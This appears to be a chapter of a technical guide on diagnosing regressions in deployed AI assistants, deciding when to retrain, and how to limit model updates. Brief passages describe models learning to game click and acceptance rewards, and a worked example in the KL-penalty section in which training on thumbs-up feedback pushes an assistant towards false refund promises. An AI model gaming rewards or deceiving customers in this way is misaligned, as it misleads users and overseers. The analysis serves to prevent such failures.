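- On March 26, it introduced a feature that cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn as well, so the model forgot why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
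- On April 16, it added an instruction that limited the length of replies. It removed the instruction on April 20.

The length limit had passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers found the damage by ablation, which means removing one part at a time and measuring the effect. They removed single lines of the prompt and ran a broader set of tests than before, one of which showed a 3% drop. The bug in the reasoning history took longer to confirm because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic has since promised that more employees will use the exact public version. Replays of old inputs should also run on that version, so that they test the system customers have.

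An outside user found useful evidence in the agent's logs before the cause was public. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without researching it first. Anthropic's account does not confirm every claim in the audit, but it describes matching symptoms.

Some investigations find no main cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes one that OpenAI's Codex team began after users complained that the agent had become worse. The team moved all employees to the public setup and removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off. A small group then spent a week solely on proposing causes and rejecting or fixing each one. To compare slices of usage, they trained models that related hourly user retention to software version, operating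 system, server cluster, hardware and other properties.

Older hardware performed slightly worse, so the team removed it. Answers also got worse in long sessions that the system had summarised several times, and these sessions were becoming more common. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Other suspected causes were harmless, including two extra newline characters in every request and two months of prompt changes. Tibo concludes that several small problems and changes in use had added up. Retraining to address the general complaint would have had no clear target.

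### What a retraining has to earn

Sometimes the model really has fallen behind, for example because customers now ask about a kind of product that it handles badly, and better documents don't help. The team then has to decide whether retraining is worth the money. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the total cost over T periods as:

C = eN × (αR + p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T)

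Here N is the number of predictions in each period, e is the cost of an error and R is the number of retrainings. Each p is the expected error rate, in one period, of the version then in use. The cost ratio α = c/(eN) is the cost of one retraining, c, divided by the cost of a period in which every prediction is wrong.

For the shop, with a period of one week, eN is $4 × 50,000 = $200,000, so α is $20,000/$200,000 = 0.1. One retraining costs as much as a failure rate 10 percentage points higher for one week. Retraining that brought the failure rate from 12% back to 10% would pay for itself in five weeks.

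This calculation leaves out the cost of testing the update and the risk that it fails. Suppose testing costs $4,900, the price of the 1,470 audits in the earlier example, and one update in ten does $30,000 of damage before the team rolls it back. The expected cost is then 20,000 + 4,900 + 3,000 = $27,900. The expected saving falls from $4,000 to $3,600 a week, because one update in ten brings no benefit, and the payback time becomes nearly eight weeks. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) also counts governance and disruption to users among the costs of retraining too early.

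The team may also doubt that the fall will last. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes a simple rule for this. Retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

P(shift) is the probability that the data have really changed. Churn cost is the cost of an unnecessary update, including the risk of making things worse, and bias cost is the loss that builds up if the data have changed and the team does nothing. Over a 13-week quarter, the shop's two-point rise would cost $52,000. If the team counts only the $20,000 for training, it should retrain when P(shift) exceeds 38%. With testing and risk included, the threshold rises to 54%. A team that saw a 50% chance of a lasting change would therefore retrain if it counted only training, but wait if it counted everything. The team should start from a higher probability after a known event, such as a price change or product launch,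 and ask for stronger evidence when there has been no such event.

The rule compares retraining with doing nothing, which is often the wrong comparison. When the returns period changed, the shift was certain and lasting, so following the rule would have led to retraining, even though correcting the help article was enough.

### How often retraining can pay

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the best number of retrainings, r*:

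r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is an upper limit on how much the error rates of two versions trained one period apart can differ on the same data. If the right-hand side is below 1, retraining cannot be worthwhile within the T periods.

If an extra week of fresh data can change the assistant's failure rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, L is 0.002 and √(0.1/0.002) is about 7.1. If the shop plans to replace the assistant in eight weeks, the limit is 0.9, which is less than one retraining, so the team should not retrain. Over a full year the limit is 44 retrainings, which is too high to be useful. The limit is useful over a year when training is very expensive. At $2 million per retraining, α would be 10 and the square root about 71, so no retraining could be worth its cost within 52 weeks.

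To work out a rough schedule, suppose the failure rate rises by 0.2 points every week after training, so that each week costs the shop $400 more than the week before. Retraining every k weeks then costs about 20,000/k + 200k dollars a week in training and extra failures. This total is lowest, at $4,000 a week, when k is 10, or about five retrainings a year. By the tenth week, the extra failures since the last training have cost about $20,000, the same as the training.

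The Cost-Aware Retraining Algorithm (CARA) is an earlier method that tunes rules of this kind on past data. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) describes three versions. The first retrains when the current cost of keeping an old model passes a threshold, the second when the accumulated cost does, and the third at a fixed interval.

CARA estimates the cost of keeping an old model by giving more weight to errors on cases that resemble what users ask about. For example, if an estate agent's customers only want mansions, a change in the price of studio flats is no reason to retrain. CARA also subtracts the cost it would estimate for the same questions from the model's original training data, so a shift towards harder questions doesn't trigger retraining if the right answers haven't changed.

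Regol and colleagues object that CARA's estimates assume data that hardly change. Their alternative, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), predicts the error rates of versions that don't exist yet:

1. Measure how past versions performed on data from later periods.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the date of use, the gap between them and measures of how far the data have shifted.
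3. In each new period, use these forecasts, with their uncertainty, to simulate the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current version.
4. Retrain if doing so gives the lower cost at the 95th percentile, a cautious estimate that leaves only a 5% chance of a higher cost. Then add the latest results and fit the regression again.

One of their tests used a model that predicts whether electricity prices in New South Wales will rise or fall. In the table, ADWIN retrains whenever it detects a shift, at a significance level of 5%. The last row shows the best possible schedule, chosen with full knowledge of the future. Costs are in units of eN. The lower-cost case has the same α as the shop.

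| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy, α = 0.1 | Total cost, α = 0.1 | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| CARA (threshold) | 0.33 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Perfect foresight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

ADWIN retrained once on average whether training was cheap or expensive, because it doesn't factor in cost. UPF retrained more when training was cheap and almost never when it was expensive, though in the cheap case it still fell well short of perfect foresight. Averaged over a range of cost ratios, UPF cost less than ADWIN on all seven datasets, by between 0.4% and 18%. CARA did slightly better than UPF on one of them, the flight-delay dataset.

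All seven tasks were classification tasks, where every prediction is either right or wrong and the labels arrive in time for the next decision. The main experiments also had data and models from seven earlier periods to learn from. A shop that has released its assistant only twice has too little history for such forecasts, so the ten-week estimate is probably the best it can do.

### Scheduled, triggered and continual updating

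*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that retraining on a schedule often works better than retraining when a trigger responds to evidence. The study covered 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings, using artificial data and data on network intrusions and loan defaults. One policy retrained at fixed intervals, another whenever the recent error rate passed a threshold, and a third whenever ADWIN detected a change.

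When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a schedule gave higher accuracy than using the triggers after both sudden and gradual changes. On the artificial data, accuracy after a sudden change was 8.6 points higher with the schedule than with the error threshold, and 9.0 points higher than with ADWIN. After a gradual change, the gaps were 9.8 and 16.0 points. The triggers did slightly better when conditions kept switching back and forth, but the difference could be due to chance.

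Both triggers used their retrainings badly. The error threshold used about two thirds or more of them on noise before the real change arrived, while ADWIN often missed gradual changes. These results count more against hasty triggers than against triggers in general. A threshold only slightly above the normal error rate will fire on noise, and in Dasari's setup every alarm triggered a retraining. A team that investigates first would avoid most of those retrainings. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) also reports a different result when labels arrive late. In that case, a cautious policy that learned when to retrain beat a fixed schedule with the same number of retrainings.

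Delays can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one of Dasari's settings, training and release took 520 steps, but the schedule called for retraining every 500 steps. A new retraining could not start until the last had finished, so the system skipped every other one. Training, testing and release together should take less time than the interval between updates.

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a more careful trigger. Their system retrains only if it has detected a change, has enough labels and has measured a real loss of accuracy. Otherwise it alerts a person. Each new version must also do well in a small trial before it replaces the old one. They tested the system on 13 streams of data. When the penalty for retraining was no greater than that for one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain constantly or at every detected change. When the penalty equaled that for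 100 wrong predictions, the careful system beat retraining at every detected change on five of the 13 streams. For the shop, one retraining costs as much as 5,000 failures, far beyond that range, so it has more reason to be careful. The study scored only accuracy and the penalty for each action. It did not count the damage from an update that, for example, teaches a model to reveal private data.

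Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many systems should never stop learning. Their argument concerns reinforcement learning in what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the system to learn an ideal policy in advance but a reward signal is still available in use. They give four reasons why such a system falls behind: its own actions change its surroundings, the world also changes on its own, people's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. Periodic retraining only delays the decline, and between retrainings the system does not use the feedback it already has.

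Their examples include Cursor's Tab and the ride-hailing company Lyft. In 2021, Lyft began to update its system for matching drivers to riders from live results. Each match moves a driver and changes the matches possible next, an effect that is hard to reproduce in training. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft had first tested the system by alternating between it and the old one.

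Dasari's results support the argument in one respect. In 54 comparisons, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining when the model made a small update after every example. But the model was a simple linear one that received the correct answer immediately after every prediction. Kongsilp's models, which trained every night on lessons that included failures, mostly got worse.

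Behdin and colleagues answer the objection that fixed systems are safer by pointing out that the performance of fixed systems also declines, and that a person then has to step in. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback version. They limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted, but they include clicks and accepted suggestions, although systems can learn to game both. They also recommend treating saved models as evolving instead of as separate versions, which would make it harder to test a version or return to it. Cursor instead released Tab as a series of fixed versions.

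| Approach | Fits when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled | Performance declines steadily, and each update needs long tests or a lot of staff time | Trains when nothing is wrong, and reacts late to sudden changes |
| Triggered | Changes are occasional, labels arrive soon and training is expensive | False alarms, missed gradual declines and wrong diagnoses |
| Continual | Results are quick, plentiful and hard to game, and one bad decision does little harm | Faulty feedback can do damage before anyone notices |

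Lyft learns within the hour whether a ride took place, but the shop may wait a month to learn whether a refund dispute is over. The shop therefore has little reason to keep changing its model's weights. It can combine the other two approaches by using alarms to start investigations and correcting articles, prompts and tools as soon as it finds a fault. Every ten weeks or so, it can assess whether fixing the remaining failures would justify the full cost of retraining, and skip the update if not.

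## Turning feedback into a change in the model

Once a team knows why the assistant fails, it has to decide where to put the correction. Anyone can read and edit a correction written in notes, documents or prompts, but one stored in the weights of an adapter or the whole model can't be read.

Suppose the shop's 14-day returns period applies only to orders placed from 1 June, and older orders keep their 30 days. An employee sees the assistant offering 30 days on a June order and corrects the draft. The correction could go to four places, listed here from easiest to hardest to undo. A skill file is a set of instructions that the system loads for one kind of task, such as returns.

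| | Note or document | Prompt or skill file | Adapter | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The new rule and its start date | A line of instruction | Several hundred example conversations | The same examples, usually mixed with older ones |
| What the system computes | An index entry for search | Nothing, or a search for the best wording | New values for the added weights | New values for all the weights |
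| What persists | Text | Text | A small file of numbers | A new copy of the model |
| Who is affected | Customers whose questions retrieve it | Everyone whose conversation loads it | Everyone served with the adapter | Everyone |
| How to inspect it | Read it and log each retrieval | Read it and compare versions | Ask test questions with the adapter on and off | Ask the old and new models the same questions |
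| How to undo it | Edit or delete the text | Restore the old text | Unload the adapter, with everything else it learned | Restore the old weights, without any later training |

### Notes, documents and prompts

A corrected help article on returns takes effect the next time the assistant searches for the topic, but the search may miss the article, or an older note may contradict it. If the assistant saved a note in spring that returns within 30 days are fine, it may now find both that note and the corrected article.

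In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) studied notes that a model writes for itself, using their own company's memory system. The model handled 97 simulated banking requests, four times each, and could already search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation it wrote one rule in the form "WHEN this happens, THEN do that". Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without notes, 10.3% with notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it was also shown the right actions after each failure. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 24.8% without notes and 39.7% with notes and these corrections.

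The notes helped almost entirely with requests the model had met before. Late in the first round, the store held lessons from most of the other tasks, but first attempts went about as well as without notes. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. Improvement on repeated requests is still useful to a shop that gets the same question hundreds of times a week. But the feedback in the test was never wrong. Even so, after solving a task with corrected notes, Mistral Large failed it the next time in 35% of cases. Tablan and colleagues also told the model that official documents override its notes, which would protect the shop from its outdated spring note.

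An instruction in the prompt is included for every reply, so the model doesn't depend on a search to find it. But the model also has to process it every time. A 50-token line about returns, included in 250,000 replies a week, adds 12.5 million tokens weekly. An instruction can also affect unrelated answers, as Anthropic found when telling Claude Code to keep replies short made it worse. Putting the line in a skill file for returns reduces both problems.

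Software can write the prompt too. A method called GEPA generates rewrites, tests them on examples and keeps the best. Another, ACE, maintains a playbook by adding, keeping or dropping entries.

### What training computes

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. Full training changes W, while LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two smaller tables, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many.

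Either way, the team needs an objective, a quantity for training to raise or lower. In the formulas below, x is the conversation so far, y is a reply, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that reply.

The simplest objective is to imitate accepted attempts, which is called supervised fine-tuning. The team collects its lessons, and training lowers

−average of ln p(y | x) over all accepted replies

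If the probability of an accepted reply rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its contribution to the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.61. The model learns to copy the whole reply, including parts that nobody checked, so a well-handled conversation from April would teach it the 30-day rule again. Training on unselected replies can also make the model worse. When Kleine Buening and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on logged replies from older models, without removing the ones that users disliked, its score for general helpfulness fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

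An employee's edit also provides a pair, the corrected draft and the original. Direct preference optimisation, the method that RLHI used on its rewrites, can train a model on such pairs. Its loss depends only on the difference between the two replies' log probabilities, each measured relative to the reference model. If the good reply's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.05 and the bad one's from 0.10 to 0.01, this difference would rise from 0 to 1.61. The training loss would improve even though the good reply had become less likely. The pairs must also include cases where "30 days" is correct. If every edit changes "30 days" to "14 days", the model may start refusing valid returns on May orders.

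Reinforcement learning from a live reward needs no example of a good reply. The assistant answers a customer, and a reward arrives later, perhaps +1 if the order record shows the right outcome. The training software subtracts the reward it expected, which gives the advantage, A. It then adjusts the weights to raise

sum over tokens of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote the reply. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, raising a token's probability from 0.10 improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. This discourages large steps based on old attempts. The method learns the returns rule slowly at first, because if "14 days" appears in only 2% of the model's replies, 49 attempts in 50 contain nothing to reinforce.

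Distillation makes use of the fact that a model often answers well when it can see the correction:

1. A copy of the model, the teacher, has the correction in view.
2. The model in training, the student, answers without seeing it.
3. At each token of the student's reply, the software compares the probabilities that the two give to every possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

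The objective is to lower

average over tokens of KL(p(· | x, h) ‖ p_teacher(· | e, x, h))

where e is the correction, h is the part of the reply already written, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. Suppose the student is about to name the returns period for a June order and gives "30" a probability of 90% and "14" 10%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 95%. The divergence is 2.38 nats. Once the student gives "14" 90%, it is only 0.02.

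The student trains on its own replies, so the data are on-policy. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher sees an expert's example answer. On a test of choosing the right software tool, seeing the answer raised the model's success rate from 42% to 100%. The teacher's outputs also stayed closer to the original model's (0.68 nats) than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples (1.26 nats). When one model learned three skills in turn, distillation preserved the earlier skills, while supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at each skill once training on the next began.

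### Online Experiential Learning and CLaaS

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build lessons from a model's experience into its weights. The model first plays a text game without knowing the rules. It then reads the records of its games one by one and adds general lessons to a list. Distillation trains the model to play as if it had the list in view. The improved model plays again, and the cycle repeats. The method builds on *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which also applied the idea to maths problems.

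In the game Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. Qwen3-1.7B won 7.3% of games at first, 23.8% with its notes in view and 31.1% after distillation, when it no longer needed the notes. With notes written by a larger model, Qwen3-4B, it won only 22.7% after distillation. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, writing lessons down first helped more than training on raw game records. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.5% to 21.4% with notes, but only to 7.8% with the raw records.

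Dong and colleagues also trained the model on replies written by the teacher instead of the student. This version won fewer games and became clearly worse at following instructions outside the game, while the on-policy version stayed close to its original level.

No reward was necessary because the game accurately showed when the player hit a wall or fell into a hole. Customers who cannot see the payment record cannot give such reliable feedback, so a support assistant that learned from them this way might record false lessons.

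*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system that trains a model while it is in use. A server stores each live attempt and its reward in a buffer. A separate process updates a LoRA adapter on random batches of these attempts, and the server loads each new version without stopping. The system discards each attempt after a set number of updates because the attempt no longer reflects what the current model would do.

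In the test, Qwen3-8B had to follow complicated instructions while another model tried to persuade it to break them, changing tactics as Qwen3-8B improved. The test had 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods that use the clipped objective above. The self-distillation method gets its training signal from written feedback.

| Method | Success on groups not yet seen | Points lost on earlier groups | Final success on all groups |
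|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past examples in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

With REINFORCE++, keeping attempts in the buffer for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Self-distillation still worked at 50.

Learning this much from 100 scenarios is impressive, and a support assistant needs to be able to resist pressure to break the rules. But an automatic checker supplied the rewards, and the customers were simulated. As Fallah and colleagues describe the system, a new adapter also goes straight to users without passing a release gate.

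Few published experiments involve real users. Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025), in *Interactive Training*, used 746 recorded sessions from 14 days of public use to update an online model that imitates a computer's screen. They report that the model improved at common tasks such as using the Firefox browser, but their only evidence is sample images.

### Different changes favour different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B and found that none was best for every kind of change. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, edit prompts. Four change all the weights, through supervised fine-tuning, distillation, reinforcement learning or training on pairs. One compresses text into a small trained cache that the model reads before each question, and one adjusts some weights for each input and then resets them.

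| Kind of change | Test | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Distillation, the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three | GEPA, which improved greatly at finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Changed facts | Facts that changed on Wikipedia over about two months | Reinforcement learning and training on pairs, by a small margin | Supervised fine-tuning and distillation, which learned almost nothing |
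| A weak trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015–2020 | Distillation and the trained cache | Reinforcement learning and both prompt methods |
| Chains of actions | Gmail tasks that build on earlier ones | ACE and supervised fine-tuning, the only methods tested | Both, as the chains grew longer |

The result on changed facts matters most for the returns rule. In the main experiment, distillation appeared to damage what the model already knew. The model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect. But many of the "changes" were only differences in formatting. In a cleaned-up version of the test with partial credit, the damage disappeared, but models trained with supervised fine-tuning or distillation still barely learned the new facts. Those trained with reinforcement learning or on pairs reached about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with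 0.17 for the untrained model. With only 50 questions and one run, even that gain could be due to chance.

None of these models would be a reliable source for the shop's returns period. The comparison also left out the obvious remedy of letting the model look up a corrected document. The share price results are rough because each year had only 50 test reports.

The comparison uses the name SDPO for training on preferred and rejected pairs, while CLaaS uses it for self-distillation from feedback, so the comparison doesn't contradict the good results in CLaaS.

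### Facts that change and skills that fail

Rerunning failed conversations with the right information in the prompt, as in the search for a cause, also helps a team choose between adding to a store and training the model. If the assistant now gets them right, the information belongs in a document or note. If it still fails, it lacks a skill and needs training. Such failures can be common. In the original tests of Tablan and colleagues' banking benchmark, the best models solved only about 40% of tasks even with all the necessary documents in the prompt.

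The returns rule passes this test, since the model answers correctly when given the new article. The team could also train the model on the rule by writing several hundred conversations about orders placed before and after 1 June and distilling them into an adapter. But the model might still answer "30 days" when a customer phrased the question in an unexpected way, and nobody could check the rule by inspecting the adapter. If the shop then allowed 45 days for Christmas orders, the adapter would be out of date, and unloading it would also remove everything else it had learned.

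Training the rule into all of the model's weights has the same drawbacks and could also change unrelated answers. If the shop changed one rule a month and retrained each time, it would spend $240,000 a year on work that an employee could do in two hours.

Partial refunds, by contrast, can go wrong even when the assistant has the right policy and prices in view. Suppose it often fails to subtract the discount on a bundle, across thousands of combinations of products. A note about one order won't help with the next. The team could first give the assistant a refund calculator, which is easy to remove. If the assistant still used the calculator wrongly, training would be worth trying.

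The right training objective depends on what the model can already do. If the model succeeds when given a written hint, distillation can teach it to succeed without one. If it fails even with the hint, it produces little worth distilling, so the team needs expert examples. If it succeeds only occasionally and the team can score the results reliably, reinforcement learning can make it succeed more often.

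### Limiting a correction to where it applies

One message can contain several kinds of feedback. An employee might write, "June orders get 14 days, not 30. A friendly example would help here. And is the blue kettle in stock?" SLIFT, a method in Li, Pan and colleagues' *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), splits such a message into parts and gives each part one of three labels. "Fix" marks something every valid reply to the original request must get right, such as the 14 days. "Spec" marks an optional improvement that suits some replies, such as the friendly example. "Null" marks anything that offers no reliable lesson about the original request, such as the kettle question.

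SLIFT then trains two adapters. The first learns only from the Fix parts, by distillation, and a second term in the objective keeps its behaviour close to the original. The second learns from the Spec parts. It takes the request and the first adapter's reply as input, and outputs either "keep", or "apply" with a short instruction. The model revises its reply only after "apply", so optional improvements aren't made in every conversation.

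On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while distilling each whole message raised it to 49.6. Four systems that stored past interactions as notes scored between 43.0 and 47.5, below the unchanged model. MemoryBench used new requests, so these low scores fit Tablan and colleagues' finding that notes help mainly with repeated tasks.

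Tests with another model, Ministral3-14B, also support separating the two kinds of feedback. Sending both kinds to the first adapter lowered the average score from 53.2 to 51.1. Training the second adapter without examples of "keep" lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 69.7% to 57.6%, probably because the adapter changed replies that were already right.

Real feedback was much less useful than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues judged the feedback fully usable in 97% of the simulated training tasks, but in only 50% of the tasks from real conversations. In the real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled just 19% of the parts as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Training on the real conversations raised Ministral's win rate on new requests from real users by only about one percentage point.

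SLIFT also does not check whether feedback is true. The model assigns the labels by comparing each part with the original request. A customer who insists that the returns period is 60 days could therefore produce a false Fix. The shop would have to check any claim about its policies against the official documents before training on it.

### One customer's correction and everyone's model

SLIFT limits a correction to certain kinds of request but not to certain users, because both of its adapters serve everyone. If one customer wants replies in formal Spanish, or never wants a replacement instead of a refund, that isn't evidence of what other customers want.

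Training can quickly adapt a model's weights to one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on follow-up messages from a simulated user who liked short, casual replies. A judge preferred the trained model's replies to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. When the user's preference flipped after 250 interactions, the model learned the opposite style. But the original model did about as well with a description of the user in its prompt. A shop's customer may write only twice a year, so a short note about them in the prompt is the better choice. Separate adapters make more sense for large groups with plenty of data, such as business clients.

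If the assistant's shared model keeps training on everyone's messages, each customer's preferences change the weights used for all the others. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) keeps preferences more separate from the weights by maintaining a written list of hypotheses about what each user prefers. The teacher and the student both receive this list, but only the teacher also receives the user's next message. The shared weights can then learn the general skill of applying such a list, while the preferences themselves stay in text that the team can correct or delete.

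A shared store, like shared weights, can spread a correction to other users without anyone noticing. Suppose a customer says that an employee promised a 60-day return, and the assistant saves this as a general rule. The next customer to ask about a late return may get the same offer. The assistant should save what a customer says only in that customer's notes. A note should move to the shared store only after an employee confirms it or it matches an official document, with a record of who approved it and when.

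Private data need stricter treatment, because a name in a shared note can turn up in a stranger's conversation. Tablan and colleagues' store serves every connected agent, and they instruct the model to save general patterns, "not one-off facts like names or account numbers". The model may not follow that instruction, so the shop should also search each note for names, addresses and order numbers before saving it. If the search misses one, the team can still find and delete it later.

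The only dependable way to remove an address from a model's trained weights is to restore an earlier version that was never trained on it. The team should therefore replace personal details with placeholders before any training, in both the customers' messages and the assistant's replies. The replies matter because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to repeat text such as "we'll collect the parcel from 12 Mill Road". Even with placeholders, the team still needs permission to use the conversations, and Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent whenever a model learns from them. For many lessons, the team can avoid using customer data by writing new examples from the general rule, such as examples of orders on either side of 1 June.

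## Limiting how far updates can move the model

Training the assistant to work out partial refunds also changes weights that it uses for everything else. Teams therefore limit how far an update can move a model, to protect what already works and to contain the damage if some lessons are wrong. Six limits are common:

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves free | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
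| Learning-rate and step caps | How far the weights move in one step or one update | The total over many updates, and the direction | Slower learning, and sometimes a smaller final gain |
| Gradient clipping | The pull of any one batch of examples | Any error that many batches share | Slow learning from rare, unusual examples |
| KL penalty | The average change in answers, where the team measures it | Changes elsewhere, or in a rare topic | Needed changes slow down as much as harmful ones |
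| Small adapter | How many weights change | How strongly those weights affect behaviour | Trouble with large new skills |
| Replay | Drift on the kinds of example replayed | Everything missing from the replayed set | Extra training, and old examples that teach old rules |
| On-policy data | Nothing strictly, but the model tends to stay near its own habits | Which of those habits the reward favours | Fresh attempts, some of them successful |

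### Steps and adapters

In the simplest form of training, each step follows this rule:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The gradient points in the direction that raises the training loss fastest, and its length shows how steep the rise is. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length but keeps its direction. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a maximum length of 1, one step can move the weights by at most 0.0001, and an update of 40 steps can move them by at most 0.004.

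A hundred such updates, or 4,000 steps, can still move the weights by 0.4 if every step points the same way. If the steps pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the weights by about 0.006 (√4,000 × 0.0001). Random mistakes among the lessons therefore do fairly little harm. A grader that accepts every false promise of a refund is worse because it pushes the model the same way each time, and a lower learning rate slows that push without changing its direction. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, sizes the step for each weight separately, but its steps can add up in the same way.

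Clipping helps with a single abnormal batch, such as conversations from an hour when the order system returned blank dates, but not with an error that appears in every batch.

A lower learning rate can preserve a model's older abilities with little loss on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of choosing software tools. Compared with the settings that gave the best tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on tests of older abilities. The trade-off was much worse when the model learned to answer questions from the American bar exam. The best fine-tuned version gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities, and limiting that loss to at most two points reduced the gain to 7.3. Training for longer at a low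 rate recovered only part of such shortfalls.

They also suggest a way to find a good learning rate with four training runs per task instead of 21. The search starts with small batches and a middling rate, then lowers the rate if older abilities fall by more than two points and raises it otherwise. With gains and losses weighted equally, this found the best settings on two tasks and settings 2.7 points worse than the best on the third.

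How far the weights move is a poor guide to how much the model forgets. Joshi and colleagues tracked this distance during training and saw no clear difference between runs that forgot a lot and runs that didn't. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran a small experiment with image classifiers. Three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers on the new task explained 96%.

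A LoRA adapter can also change a model's behaviour substantially, even though its file is small. An adapter of rank 16 can change each layer in at most 16 independent directions, but nothing in its design limits the size of the change in each direction.

### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty acts on the model's answers instead of its weights. Training tries to raise

E[r] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E[r] is the average reward for the model's own replies. β is the price, in reward, of each nat of divergence. For a request x and a reply y, the best possible model under this objective is

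π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this solution π\*. For each request, the objective equals β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π\*). Training cannot change the first term, and the second is highest, at zero, when π is equal to π\*.

The formula means that training multiplies the odds between two replies by exp(difference in reward/β). In the earlier example of refunds that failed, 80% of customers gave a thumbs-up to a false promise and 20% to an honest reply. If a thumbs-up earns a reward of 1, a false promise earns 0.6 more on average. The assistant originally made false promises in 2% of these cases, and training to the optimum would give:

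| β | Odds of a false promise multiplied by | False promises after training | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 5% | 0.02 nats |
| 0.3 | 7.4 | 13% | 0.14 nats |
| 0.1 | 403 | 89% | 3.1 nats |

The larger β is, the more the answers depend on the reference model rather than the reward. A value of β means little without the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

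The penalty applies just as strongly to improvements. If the assistant calculated partial refunds correctly 2% of the time before the update, and correct answers earned 0.6 more reward than wrong ones, a β of 0.6 would limit correct answers to 5% too. No finite reward can introduce a reply that the reference model never gives.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured how much a KL penalty impedes learning when added to ordinary fine-tuning. On three versions of an arithmetic task in which symbols such as plus and minus had swapped meanings, the model got 30% to 38% of the answers right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. But the penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with 70,000 speakers, where it scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without. The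 penalty seems to impede learning most when a task contradicts what the model already does, as a changed returns period does.

### How small changes add up

Pinsker's inequality turns a divergence into a limit on behaviour. For any outcome A,

|π(A) − π_ref(A)| ≤ √(KL/2)

With a KL of 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.1. No outcome's probability can have moved by more than ten percentage points.

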